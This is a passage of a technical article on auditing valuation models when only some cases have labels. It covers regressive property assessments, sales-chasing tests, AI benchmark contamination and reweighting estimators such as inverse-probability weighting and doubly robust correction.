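The model's predictions vary less than the true values, so cheap homes are valued too high and expensive homes too low. Berry describes the extreme case of an assessor who knows nothing about the unsold homes and values each one at the average price. R² is then zero, and every home worth less than the average is overvalued. Real assessors know more, but often not much more. In the median county in Berry's data, assessed values explained 49% of the variation in sale prices.

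Unlike the slope that comes from price noise, this one describes real overvaluation, and perfect price data would not remove it. When both causes are present, the slope on price is:

Slope = −(var(w) + var(u)) / (var(v) + var(u))

For the same city, with an R² of 0.8, that is −0.06 / 0.26, or about −0.23. Omitted features and price noise affect the numerator in the same way. If a home sells for less than the model's estimate, the cause may be damp that the records omit or a seller in a hurry, and an auditor with only one price per home can't tell which.

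### Calibrated, or unfair?

People who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about whether a model with a slope of −0.2 is biased. In *A review of vertical equity measures in property assessments*, IAAO's Statistical Tools and Measures Task Force (2023) treats the slope as a flaw in the test. It warns that two of the standard regressions, Paglin and Fogarty's and Cheng's, have a "regressivity bias" when the assessed values come from a regression.

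The argument for calling the model calibrated is that the assessor could not improve the model's values without better records. Among homes that the model values at $200,000, some are worth more and some less, and the records don't show which. Moving each prediction a quarter further from the average would remove the slope, but it would also raise the typical error, in logs, from 0.22 to 0.25 and leave the homes with the highest predicted values overvalued on average.

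Regressivity caused by features hidden from assessors can be called unfair because the law bases the tax on market value. The owner of a home with a rotten roof pays too much whether or not the assessor could have known about the roof, and undervaluing a home across town does not compensate that owner. In a July 2021 draft, Berry accepts that regressivity "may be unavoidable" while important features stay hidden from assessors, but concludes that this puts the fairness of the tax itself in question.

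An audit of who bears the tax should use the slope in true value, because it describes what owners pay. Calibration tests whether the assessor made good use of the records. A model can be well calibrated and still overcharge the owners of cheap homes, so an audit report should give both results.

### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy is to sort homes by an average of price and the model's value, as the PRB and the VEI do. In logs, if a fair model has random error e and prices have noise u, the slope of the value-to-price ratio on this average is proportional to var(e) − var(u). The two biases cancel if the model's error and the price noise are equally large. If prices are noisier, the fair model still looks somewhat regressive, and if the model is noisier, it looks somewhat progressive.

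The average works less well when the model compresses its predictions. The table shows the slopes for two models in the imaginary city, both with price noise of 0.1. The fair model's random error is also 0.1, and the compressed model has an R² of 0.8.

| Log ratio regressed on | Fair model with random error | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| True value, with noise-free ratios | 0 | −0.20 |
| Sale price | −0.04 | −0.23 |
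| Model's value | +0.04 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0 | −0.14 |

Averaging gives the right answer for the fair model but underestimates the compressed model's slope by nearly a third. The regression on the model's own value does not detect the compression at all.

Another approach uses an instrument, a third variable z that rises and falls with true value but is unrelated to the noise in the price. The estimated slope is then cov(a − p, z) / cov(p, z), and the noise drops out of both covariances.

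Clapp's 1990 instrument comes from the same sales. It equals 1 for a home in the top third by both price and assessed value, −1 for one in the bottom third by both, and 0 for the rest. Using it assumes that noise is too small to move many homes between groups. In a revised paper, Amornsiripanitch questions whether that holds in today's housing market, where individual prices can be far from value. Birch and Sunderman (2014) point out in *Regression Modeling for Vertical and Horizontal Property Tax Inequity* that even when Clapp's instrument deals with noise, the estimate can be wrong if the regression leaves out differences between neighbourhoods.

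An auditor can also replace a home's sale price with a predicted price. Weber and McMillen (2006), in *Valuing Land and Improvements in Thin Markets*, did this for Chicago sales from 2001 to 2003 and found much less regressivity than with actual prices. A related method uses the average price of other nearby homes as an instrument, leaving out the home itself so that its own bargaining luck can't affect the average.

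McMillen and Singh (2022), in *Measures of Vertical Inequality in Assessments*, conclude that regression-based measures are seriously flawed because they tend to indicate regressivity even where there is none. McMillen and Singh would supplement the PRD with measures that compare the whole distribution of prices with the whole distribution of assessments, such as Gini coefficients and the Suits index, which economists use to judge whether a tax is progressive. They calculated all of these measures for 48 large central-city counties.

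Comparing the distributions of assessments and prices avoids the regression, but noise still spreads prices out more than values. If log values in the imaginary city follow a normal distribution, the Gini coefficient is 0.282 for prices and 0.276 for perfectly fair assessments, which falsely suggests slight regressivity. IAAO's task force recommends no single test and advises assessors to report several, including Clapp's and the Gini-based ones.

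### How much of the American pattern is real

Amornsiripanitch applied the neighbourhood-price method to more than 20 million sales of single-family homes, excluding California and Massachusetts. The study compared homes sold in the same year within the same tax code area, a small district where every home has the same statutory tax rate and tax-funded services. Within these areas, the median effective tax rate (tax bill divided by sale price) was 46% higher for the cheapest tenth of homes than for the most expensive tenth.

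The 2021 draft and the revised version use different instruments and reach different estimates.

| | 2021 draft | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on sale price | −0.31 | −0.323 |
| Instrument | Other sales in the same census block group | Sales in the same census tract but outside the block group |
| Assumption about price noise | Independent from home to home | Independent between block groups |
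| Slope with the instrument | −0.12 | −0.079 |
| Share attributed to noise | About 60% | About 75% |

The study treats each block group, a small census area, as a neighbourhood. A tract contains several block groups. The revision allows for noise that neighbours share, such as when wealthy buyers from out of town overpay for several homes on the same few streets. Even at the smaller slope of −0.079, a $100,000 home has an effective tax rate about 20% higher than a $1 million home.

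Berry thinks noise explains far less. The January 2021 draft covers 26 million residential sales from 2006 to 2016 in about 2,600 counties, also without California. Comparing sales within the same county and year, Berry estimates a slope of −0.34. (The draft interprets this as a 34% fall in the ratio when price doubles, but the correct figure is about 21%.)

To test whether noise could produce such a slope, Berry simulated perfect assessments and set each price equal to the assessment plus random noise. The slope was −0.005 with 5% noise and −0.02 with 10%. It matched the real slope only when noise was between 35% and 40% of the price, which Berry considers implausible. The simulation rules out noise as the whole explanation, but it doesn't measure how much noise real prices contain.

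Berry's test of 1.7 million homes that sold twice, at least three years apart, gives more direct evidence. If the gap between a home's first price and its assessed value were only bargaining luck, it should not help predict the second price. But the first price remained a strong predictor after controlling for assessed value, and a much better one than the assessed value itself, so buyers were paying for something lasting that the assessments had missed.

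Berry also compared ratios with census data on neighbourhoods, which individual bargaining luck can't affect. Ratios were higher in tracts with lower home values, incomes and education. When Berry predicted prices from tract characteristics alone, the slope was −0.11, similar to Amornsiripanitch's estimates. The slope on sale price was negative in 1,701 of 1,749 counties. When Berry used the tract's median home value instead, the slope was negative in 1,193 counties (significantly so in 648) and significantly positive in 172. Berry expects the true number of regressive counties to lie between the two counts.

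Both authors find real regressivity, but their estimates of the noise are hard to reconcile. If noise alone explained the difference between −0.323 and −0.079, it would have to make up about 26% of the variance in log prices. If log value has a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical pricing error would be about 30%, which is a lot to attribute to luck in bargaining.

A more likely explanation is that the instrument removes some real error along with the noise. For a compressed model, the slope with an instrument is −cov(w, z) / cov(v, z). Other homes' prices can reveal that a whole neighbourhood is more desirable than the records suggest, but not that one home in it has a rotten roof. If the records missed only features specific to individual homes, cov(w, z) would be zero, and so would the instrumented slope, even if the true slope were −0.2. The census comparison has the same limitation,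 as Berry acknowledges, because it ignores differences within a tract.

This could also explain part of the drop from −0.12 to −0.079. Moving the instrument outside the block group removes noise that neighbours share, but it also removes real valuation errors they share. The 60% and 75% figures are therefore better read as the share of the slope that nearby prices can't confirm than as the share that is false. The true slope probably lies between the instrumented and uninstrumented figures, though it could fall outside that range.

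Amornsiripanitch gives another reason to think −0.079 is too small. The sample contains only homes that sold, and unsold homes are more likely to be in areas with few sales, where other research has found more regressive assessments. In Chicago, however, Weber and McMillen found that extremely high and extremely low assessments were both more common in areas with few sales.

### Do more accurate models reduce regressive error?

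If limited records cause compression, better records should make assessments both more accurate and less regressive. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, using 26 million sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. They trained simulated valuation models on earlier sales in each county and tested them on sales from the most recent year. They measured accuracy by average percentage error and fairness mainly by the PRD.

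One experiment compared a sparse model, which used three property characteristics, with a richer one that added between one and 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those.

The other experiment added census data on neighbourhoods, such as income and education but not race, to a model that already used each home's current assessment. It left out states that cap assessment increases. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those. In the other nine, one improved and the other worsened. The high success rates apply only to counties where both measures changed significantly, and in most counties they did not.

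The agreement between accuracy and fairness is less surprising than 907 out of 908 suggests. For two models with the same average prediction, an identity in the paper implies:

Change in slope = ½ × (change in var(a) − change in MSE) / var(p)

MSE is the mean squared error of the log predictions. When a calibrated model gains useful information, the variance of its predictions rises by exactly as much as its MSE falls, so the slope must move towards zero. The experiments used other measures and a later year's sales, so the error and the slope weren't certain to improve together, but any well-fitted model should come close to this pattern.

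Improving accuracy in other ways can make regressive error worse. The paper's example is assessment appeals in Cook County, Illinois, where owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023. Successful appeals correct real overvaluations, but mostly of expensive homes, so the assessments as a whole can become both more accurate and more regressive.

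Noise in prices affects these comparisons less than it affects the estimated level of regressivity. Smith and colleagues argue that the bias in a regression slope cancels when they compare two models on the same sales, as long as the bias doesn't depend on the valuation method. By the formulas above, price noise slightly shrinks the difference between the models' slopes but doesn't change its sign. The finding that 98% of counties currently have regressive assessments is more vulnerable to price noise, because it depends on the slope on sale price.

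Training and testing both used homes that sold. Smith and colleagues compared sold homes with all assessed homes in 2023 and found similar averages. Sold homes had 1,885 square feet and 3.21 bedrooms, compared with 1,876 square feet and 3.21 bedrooms for all assessed homes, and were about four years newer. The researchers also repeated the census experiment for ten counties, giving extra weight to sales from block groups where few homes sell. Of the 20 estimates, 19 kept their sign and 16 kept their statistical significance.

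Weighting changed the size of the improvement considerably in some counties, although the researchers conclude that it makes no substantial difference. In Franklin County, Ohio, the reduction in average error grew from 4.4 to 11.0 percentage points. In Rankin County, Mississippi, it shrank from 4.8 to 0.6 and was no longer significant. The weights also correct only for differences between block groups in how often homes sell. If the homes that sell within a block group are mostly the renovated ones, weighting doesn't correct for how they differ from the unsold homes.

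## Checking whether labelled and unlabelled cases were treated alike

Using sold homes to judge a model's values for unsold ones assumes the model valued both the same way. If an assessor looks up each sale price and adjusts that home's value to match, the sold homes' ratios measure only how closely the assessor copied the prices. IAAO makes equal treatment of sold and unsold homes a condition of any valid ratio study.

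### Equal treatment and representativeness

Representativeness is about which kinds of case have labels. The imaginary city's sales are unrepresentative because too few come from District A, but weighting can correct for this.

Labelled and unlabelled cases are treated alike if the model's outputs for both are produced in the same way. Suppose an assessor values unsold homes from their features alone, but values sold homes after also seeing their sale prices. The errors on sold homes are then no guide to the errors on unsold homes, however many homes sell and however typical they are. Even a random sample of homes would not help if the assessor knew which homes were in it and adjusted their values. IAAO's draft discusses both equal treatment and how typical the sold homes are under "representativeness", but an auditor should check them separately because weighting can't repair unequal treatment.

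To check whether the labelled cases are representative, the auditor compares their recorded features with those of the unlabelled cases. For categories, the auditor compares shares. The city's 200 sales include 60 from District A, while a representative sample of that size would include about 120. For a quantity such as floor area, the auditor can divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, which puts features with different units on one scale. If sold homes average 1,500 square feet and unsold homes 1,600, with a standard deviation of 500, the gap is 0.2 standard deviations.

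If only mid-sized homes sell, their average floor area may match the average for all homes, even though the sales contain no evidence about the smallest and largest ones. The auditor should therefore compare the share of homes in each size band as well as the averages. To check many features together, the auditor can train a classifier to predict which homes sold and test it on homes left out of the training. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found little difference between the groups. None of these checks can detect differences in unrecorded features, such as renovations.

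New homes need separate handling because nearly all of them have just sold. *Detecting Biased Samples in Assessment* (Denne, 2017) recommends excluding them in many cases, or giving them only enough weight to represent themselves.

### What counts as sales chasing

Assessors disagree about which changes they may make after a home sells. Whitcomb, Keefe and colleagues (2013), in *MAAO Sales Ratio Committee 2013 Fall Conference Seminar*, took Minnesota assessors through six scenarios. Five were sales chasing under IAAO's definition, but only two were under the state revenue department's, since the department objects only to subjective changes, such as a higher quality grade, that the assessor doesn't also consider for similar unsold homes.

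In one disputed scenario, a sale leads an assessor to discover that a home is smaller than the records show, and the assessor measures it and corrects the record. The department allows this, and the correction makes the home's value more accurate. But similar mistakes remain in the records of unsold homes, so the model has better data on the homes that the audit will examine. IAAO's broader definition is the right one for an audit, even if the assessor did nothing improper.

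An example shows how much chasing can make a model look more accurate than it is. A town has 1,000 homes, of which 100 sell. Twenty of the sold homes have a ratio of 1.00, and there are ten homes at each of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.10, 1.20, 1.30 and 1.40. The unsold homes have the same mix. The assessor then revalues the 40 sold homes with the largest errors at exactly their sale prices.

| | Sold homes, before | Sold homes, after | Unsold homes |
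|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COD | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Ratios within 2% of the median | 20% | 60% | 20% |

A ratio study would now give a COD of 6%, which is excellent for ordinary homes, although the COD for the whole town is 18.6%. Chasing can also hide an error in the overall level of valuations. If the model had valued every home at 85% of its market value, revaluing 51 of the 100 sold homes at their sale prices would raise the sample's median ratio to 1.00. The unsold homes would stay at 0.85, so those 51 buyers would pay tax on the full value of their homes while most of their neighbours paid on 85% of theirs.

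IAAO cautions that a COD within the normal range doesn't rule out chasing. If the town's assessor had moved every sold home's value three-quarters of the way to its sale price, the COD would be 5%, just inside that range.

### Comparing sold and unsold homes

When an auditor has two years of values for every home, IAAO recommends comparing the median percentage change for sold homes with that for unsold homes. The comparison excludes homes that were physically altered, put to a new use or revalued on appeal. A statistically significant gap of more than 5 percentage points, such as a 10% rise for sold homes and 4% for unsold ones, probably indicates sales chasing. IAAO sets a minimum size because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a large sample.

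This test would miss the unequal treatment in the town above. The assessor raised the values of 20 sold homes, lowered those of 20 and left 60 unchanged. If no other values changed that year, the median change is zero for both groups. A Mann–Whitney test would miss the difference too, because the increases and decreases balance. But the assessor changed the values of 40% of sold homes and no unsold homes, so the auditor should compare the whole distribution of changes as well as the medians.

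Changes to subjective ratings can also reveal sales chasing. *Selective Reappraisal (sales chasing) Testing* (2013), a guide from the Minnesota assessors' association (MAAO), compares how often appraisers changed the quality grade, effective age or other ratings of sold and unsold homes. If appraisers regraded the quality of 8% of sold homes and 4% of unsold homes, the gap would be under 5 percentage points, but sold homes would be twice as likely to be regraded. MAAO therefore warns against applying the tolerance for value changes to these rates.

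The auditor must also define "sold" by whether the appraiser could have known about the sale before the values became final. For the January 2013 assessment, MAAO counted sales from February 2012 to January 2013 instead of the official study period, October 2011 to September 2012. Using the official period would have classed as unsold some homes whose prices the appraiser had seen.

Comparing changes can only detect chasing that happened between the two years compared. If an assessor chased a sale three years ago and hasn't touched the home since, this year's change will look normal. The auditor can look for older chasing by comparing the current values per square foot of sold and unsold homes, which requires only one year of data. But sold homes may really be worth more per square foot, for instance because of better locations, so the comparison works best among very similar homes.

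### Why pooled comparisons mislead

Denne warns that combining neighbourhoods can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. The imaginary city can show both a false alarm and a missed case. The table gives the percentage rise in value for each group of homes.

| | Equal treatment: sold | Equal treatment: unsold | Chasing: sold | Chasing: unsold |
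|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A (60 sold, 540 unsold) | 2% | 2% | 16% | 10% |
| District B (140 sold, 260 unsold) | 10% | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Citywide median | 10% | 2% | 8% | 10% |

When sold and unsold homes are treated equally, their citywide medians differ by 8 points, well above IAAO's threshold, only because most sales were in District B, where all values rose faster. With chasing, the values of sold homes rose 6 points more than those of unsold homes in each district, but the citywide median is lower for sold homes.

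Denne's remedy is to test at the most local level possible. The worked example covers 117 neighbourhoods with between 5 and 37 sales each. With that many tests at the 5% level, about six would be significant by chance even if nobody had chased a sale, but thirteen were significant. Denne then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i / 117, and only four neighbourhoods remain significant.

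In three of those four, the median change was 0% for both sold and unsold homes, and in the other it was 2% for sold homes and 0% for unsold. None of these differences would reach IAAO's 5-point threshold. But the three ties don't show that the assessor treated sold and unsold homes alike, because the median stays at 0% when most values don't change. Denne's test may have detected changes to a minority of homes, so an auditor should look at the individual records in all four.

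### Tests that need only sales, and an independent model

An outside auditor may not have values for unsold homes, but can instead compare sales from before and after the date when the assessor could no longer change values. The assessor could not have adjusted values to match the later sale prices, so if the earlier ratios are significantly better, and by enough to matter, IAAO rejects the earlier result and keeps the later one.

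Whitcomb and colleagues give two examples, each comparing three months of sales before 1 March with three months after.

| | 2012, before | 2012, after | 2004, before | 2004, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 111 | 284 | 92 | 154 |
| Median ratio | 101.05% | 99.45% | 82.69% | 77.57% |
| COD | 7.02% | 8.11% | 13.99% | 13.45% |

The 2012 results are close. The fall in the 2004 median could indicate chasing, but rising prices also lower the ratios of later sales. Prices would have to rise by 6.6% in three months to explain the whole fall. The COD was slightly better after the deadline, whereas with chasing it is usually worse. An auditor would need to adjust the prices for market changes before drawing a conclusion, and can't run the test until enough later sales have taken place.

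Another test looks for too many ratios near the centre. If ratios follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the share within 2% of a mean of 1 is:

Expected share = 2Φ(0.02 / σ) − 1

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. For σ = 0.05, the expected share is 31%. This spread corresponds to a COD of about 4%, which many valuers consider unachievable in most markets. IAAO therefore treats a share of 32% or more as a strong sign of chasing, provided there are at least 30 sales. The town whose assessor revalued 40 homes at their exact prices would fail this test, with a share of 60%. Moving every value three-quarters of the way to its price would leave the share at 20%, and the test would not detect it.

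The 32% threshold also misses moderate amounts of exact chasing. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Example ratio study* simulates 1,000 ratios with a standard deviation of 15%, then replaces 100 of them with exactly 1. This raises the expected share within 2% of 1 from about 11% to 20%. To reach the threshold, an assessor would have to set the assessed values of about 24% of sold homes equal to their sale prices. The office's software still flags the altered sample, and a graph of the cumulative distribution shows a jump at 1.

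IAAO gives lower thresholds for markets where a small spread is harder to achieve, including 11% for a minimum COD of 12%. But the thresholds don't account for sampling error. An unmanipulated sample of 1,000 ratios with a standard deviation of 15% would reach the 11% threshold about a third of the time.

The auditor can also build an independent valuation model from the sales, apply it to unsold homes and use its estimates in place of their missing prices. If the assessor's values average 100% of price for sold homes but 85% of the independent estimates for similar unsold homes, chasing is a likely explanation. IAAO wants a different analyst to build this model, using a different statistical method and different variables, so that the two models are less likely to share faults.

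The independent model is still trained on homes that sold. If sold homes are more often renovated and the records omit renovations, it will overestimate the values of unsold homes, and the assessor's values for them will look too low. The comparison is also more useful for checking the overall level of the assessor's values than their spread. Estimates from two models that use similar records tend to be closer to each other than to real prices, so the COD is usually lower than it would be against sale prices.

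If the evidence points to sales chasing, the auditor has to redo the ratio study before recommending a revaluation or any other correction. IAAO prefers to use sales from after the values became final, with prices adjusted back to the valuation date. Studies that use independent appraisals of unsold homes are vulnerable too, because an assessor who learns which homes are in the sample can adjust their assessed values, so IAAO advises keeping the sample secret until the values are final.

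### When an AI model has seen the test

AI developers measure their models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. If a model learned those answers in training, which is called contamination, its score does not show how well it handles new tasks. As in sales chasing, the labelled cases have not been treated like the unlabelled ones. The problem comes from testing a model on the cases it learned from, not from the learning itself. Valuation models also learn from sales, and IAAO notes that a model that fits its training sales too closely has the same practical effect as sales chasing.

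SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects, became a standard measure of coding ability after its release in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 named the function the original programmers had changed and the condition they had added.

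OpenAI also examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In one, the tests required a function name that was not in the problem statement. A model that passes such a test may well have seen the answer.

The 59.4% figure can't be applied to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones that o3 had struggled with. The figure represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of those could be solved without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could reach without it would be about 84%, compared with the best reported score of 80.9%. The investigation shows that models had seen some answers, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

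A benchmark can avoid contamination and still have incorrect labels. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

Searching the training data for test questions isn't enough to rule out contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that filters that look for matching words miss rephrased questions. A model may also have been trained on the sources behind a question it has never seen, such as the published case reports behind a private medical benchmark. The paper's broadest category covers new questions whose structure is very familiar from training. This is closer to a problem of representativeness, because the score would still fairly indicate how well the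 model does on other tasks with the same structure.

### Scores before and after a training cutoff

Outside researchers rarely have a model's training data, so they often compare its scores on items published before and after its training cutoff, the date when that data is supposed to end. This is like comparing sales before and after an assessor's deadline.

Some of these comparisons show large gaps. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions. Every model with enough questions resolved before its cutoff was 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on those than on later ones. Removing questions that might be contaminated left 94 of 208 and changed the ranking of the models so much that its correlation with the original was 0.53. Claude Opus fell from second to ninth, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

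The evidence for individual models can be weak. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 55.6% on 27 earlier questions and 39.8% on 181 later ones, but a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +36 points. Some of the changes in the rankings are probably also due to chance, since a score based on 94 questions can easily be off by several points.

Other studies find little or no gap. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1 had a correct answer among its top five 74.4% of the time in earlier periods and 72.8% in later ones, and the interval for the difference includes zero. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent fall in scores on recent exams.

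*InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden drop for six recent model configurations on programming problems, but its method makes a drop hard to see. For each year, it averages the scores on all problems from that year onwards. Suppose a model scores 80% on each of the first five years of problems and 50% on each of the next five. The average would slide from 65% to 50% over several years, whereas plotting each year's score separately would show the sudden drop.

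A small gap can also mean that both sets of items are contaminated. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) compared scores on the development and test sets of a language test, without relying on dates. The model mDeBERTa, whose developers disclosed training on the development data, scored 100% on the development set in English and 89% on the test set. XLM-R-large showed almost no gap, scoring 99.8% and 100%, but it averaged only 52.3% in languages where the researchers considered the data uncontaminated. It may have seen both sets, though it could also be worse at those languages.

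The comparison with property assessment fails because an auditor can adjust later sale prices for changes in the market, but no equivalent index exists for the difficulty of exam questions. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on problems from before its cutoff. All the models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the results for two other competitions were mixed or reversed. Contamination should not make older problems harder, so a reversed gap suggests that difficulty varied from year to year. The Polish study therefore wrongly treats better scores on older exams as proof of leakage.

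The training cutoff is also less definite than an assessor's deadline. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* points out that a stated cutoff doesn't identify which documents were used in training. A question published after the cutoff may reuse older material that the model has seen.

To allow for differences in difficulty, an auditor can compare two models with different training cutoffs on the same questions. Suppose one model's training data end in January 2025 and another's in January 2026. The older model scores 60% on questions from 2025 and 55% on questions from 2026, while the newer model scores 80% and 65%. Only the newer model could have seen the 2025 questions. Its score falls by 15 points and the older model's by 5, so if the change in difficulty affects both models equally, about 10 points of the newer model's score on the 2025 questions come from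 exposure. That assumption may fail if one model is much stronger than the other.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on original and rewritten versions of the same benchmark questions, as *Test of Time* (2025) describes. The rewriting might change the names and numbers in a maths problem, for example. A lower score on the rewritten versions suggests memorisation, provided that they are no harder, but the check can't detect a model that learned the underlying source material.

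*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) instead tests whether showing a model other examples from a dataset makes it more confident in the right answers. Examples usually help with unfamiliar data, but they can disrupt answers the model has memorised. Across six models, the resulting contamination score was typically 5 to 15 points higher for benchmark years released before the training cutoff than for later ones. The method compares each model with itself on the same questions, so differences in difficulty should affect this score less than they affect accuracy.

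The simplest solution is to use only items from after every model's cutoff, but that can leave very few. The maths-proof study kept 29 problems, 20% of its dataset, for its main analysis. If each problem were marked simply right or wrong, a score of 50% on 29 problems would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

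## Correcting for recorded differences

Even when a model has treated labelled and unlabelled cases alike, the two groups may contain different kinds of case. If the recorded features capture every difference that matters, an auditor can correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are less often labelled. In the imaginary city, the estimated share of homes overvalued by more than 10% is 19% before the correction and 28% after it.

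### Two assumptions

The correction first assumes that selection depends only on recorded features:

Y ⊥ S | X

If the model's prediction also depends only on X, labelled and unlabelled cases with the same features have the same error rate, so E[L | X, S = 1] = E[L | X, S = 0]. When the model uses inputs that the auditor doesn't have, the auditor should add the prediction to X. X can also include features that the model ignores, if they are recorded for every case.

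The second assumption is overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of a label. If π(X) stands for the selection probability, P(S = 1 | X), then for some fixed ε:

π(X) ≥ ε > 0

Kang and Schafer (2008) concede in *Demystifying Double Robustness* that the first assumption is unrealistic in many applications, but they use it as a benchmark for exploring other assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still needs both assumptions to give a single answer about the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness. It can give only a range if the person who decided which cases got labels saw information that isn't in the data.

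### Three estimators

The simplest method, post-stratification, divides the population into strata and weights each stratum's error rate by its share of the population:

Corrected rate = Σₕ (Nₕ / N) × L̄ₕ

Nₕ is the number of cases in stratum h, N is the total, and L̄ₕ is the error rate among the stratum's labelled cases. For the city, the estimate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%. This assumes that the model also overvalued 40% of the 540 unsold homes in District A and 10% of the 260 in District B. Adding those 242 homes to the 38 overvalued homes that sold would give 280 out of 1,000.

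The second method, inverse-probability weighting, weights each labelled case by one over its selection probability:

Corrected rate = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ Lᵢ / π(Xᵢ)

A home in District A had a 10% chance of selling, so each sold home there stands for 10 homes. In District B the chance was 35%, so each stands for 2.86.

| | District A | District B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold homes | 60 | 140 | 200 |
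| Weight | 10 | 2.86 | |
| Homes they stand for | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Overvalued sold homes | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Overvalued homes they stand for | 240 | 40 | 280 |

The answer is again 28%. Post-stratification fails with many features because some strata have hardly any labelled cases. Weighting can handle more features because the auditor can estimate π with a logistic regression or another classifier.

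The right weight depends on which groups the classifier compares. If it separates sold homes from unsold ones, the weight is 1/π. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023) describes software from Meta that instead compares the sample with the whole target population, so a sold home can appear in both groups. If p is the probability that a record in this comparison comes from the sample, the weight is (1 − p)/p. For District A, p is 60/660 and the weight is 10, as before. An auditor who used 1/p by mistake would get weights of 11 and 3.86, and a corrected rate of 26.5% after dividing by the sum of the weights.

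The third method, the doubly robust estimator, adds a model of the error, m(X), which predicts how likely the audited model is to be wrong on each kind of case:

Corrected rate = (1/N) × Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Sᵢ (Lᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / π(Xᵢ) ]

The first term averages the predicted error over every case, labelled or not. The second uses the labelled cases to measure how far those predictions are off, then weights the result to represent the population. Kang and Schafer trace this formula to survey statisticians in the 1970s.

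Suppose the auditor's error model is wrong and predicts a 19% error rate in both districts. The 60 sold homes in District A have 24 errors, 12.6 more than the predicted 11.4. The sold homes in District B have 14 errors, 12.6 fewer than the predicted 26.6. With the right weights, 10 for District A and 2.86 for District B, the correction is (12.6 × 10 − 12.6 × 2.86) / 1,000, or 9 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 19% to 28%.

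Suppose the error model is right but the auditor gives every sold home a weight of 5, as if all homes were equally likely to sell. In each district, the predicted and actual errors among sold homes match, so the correction is zero whatever the weights, and the estimate stays at the average prediction of 28%.

| | Right weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Right error model | 28% | 28% |
| Wrong error model | 28% | 19% |

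With both models wrong, the method returns the uncorrected rate. In general, if π̂ and m̂ are the auditor's estimates and π and m are the true values, the bias is:

Bias = E[ (π/π̂ − 1) × (m − m̂) ]

The bias is zero if either factor is zero everywhere, and small if both models are only slightly wrong. If π/π̂ is off by 10% and the error model by two percentage points, the bias is at most 0.2 points. This makes it safer to estimate both models with flexible machine learning, provided the auditor fits them on one part of the data and calculates the corrected rate on another.

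### Predicting error in a new population

The same approach can estimate how a model will perform somewhere it has never been used. Suppose a second city has the same two types of district, but 90% of its homes are in the cheaper type. If each type has the same error rate in both cities, the model will overvalue 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37% of the second city's homes. The weight for each sold home in the first city becomes 1/π multiplied by its district type's share of homes in the second city divided by that type's share in the first. The weights are 10 × 0.9/0.6 = 15 for District A and 2.86 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.71 for District B.

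Ulichney and Coston developed a doubly robust estimator for this problem and tested it on records from American intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of patients. In the first experiment they simulated the outcomes and the selection of labels, so they knew the true error. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that adjusted only for the different mix of patients overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as selection depended more on patients' features. A method that adjusted only for selection was roughly unbiased at the original hospital but not at the others. Their estimator's advantage was smaller when its accuracy was measured by random variation and bias together. One of the simpler methods did about as well at two hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain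 to rank the methods.

The second experiment used real laboratory tests, which have results only for patients whose doctors ordered them. At two of the hospitals, adjusting for selection alone gave a much lower estimate of the error in predicting raised BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, than the doubly robust method did. Because the true error is unknown, this difference shows that the choice of method matters but not which estimate is right. In further simulations, every method became biased when selection depended on an unrecorded variable that also affected the outcome.

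Researchers have begun to use the same estimator to evaluate generative AI. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines human ratings from an unrepresentative sample with ratings from a judge model prompted to answer as different kinds of people. The estimator uses the judge's ratings to help predict the missing human ratings and corrects the judge's errors using the available human ratings.

### What weighting costs

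Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. Sarig and colleagues measure the loss with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

Effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

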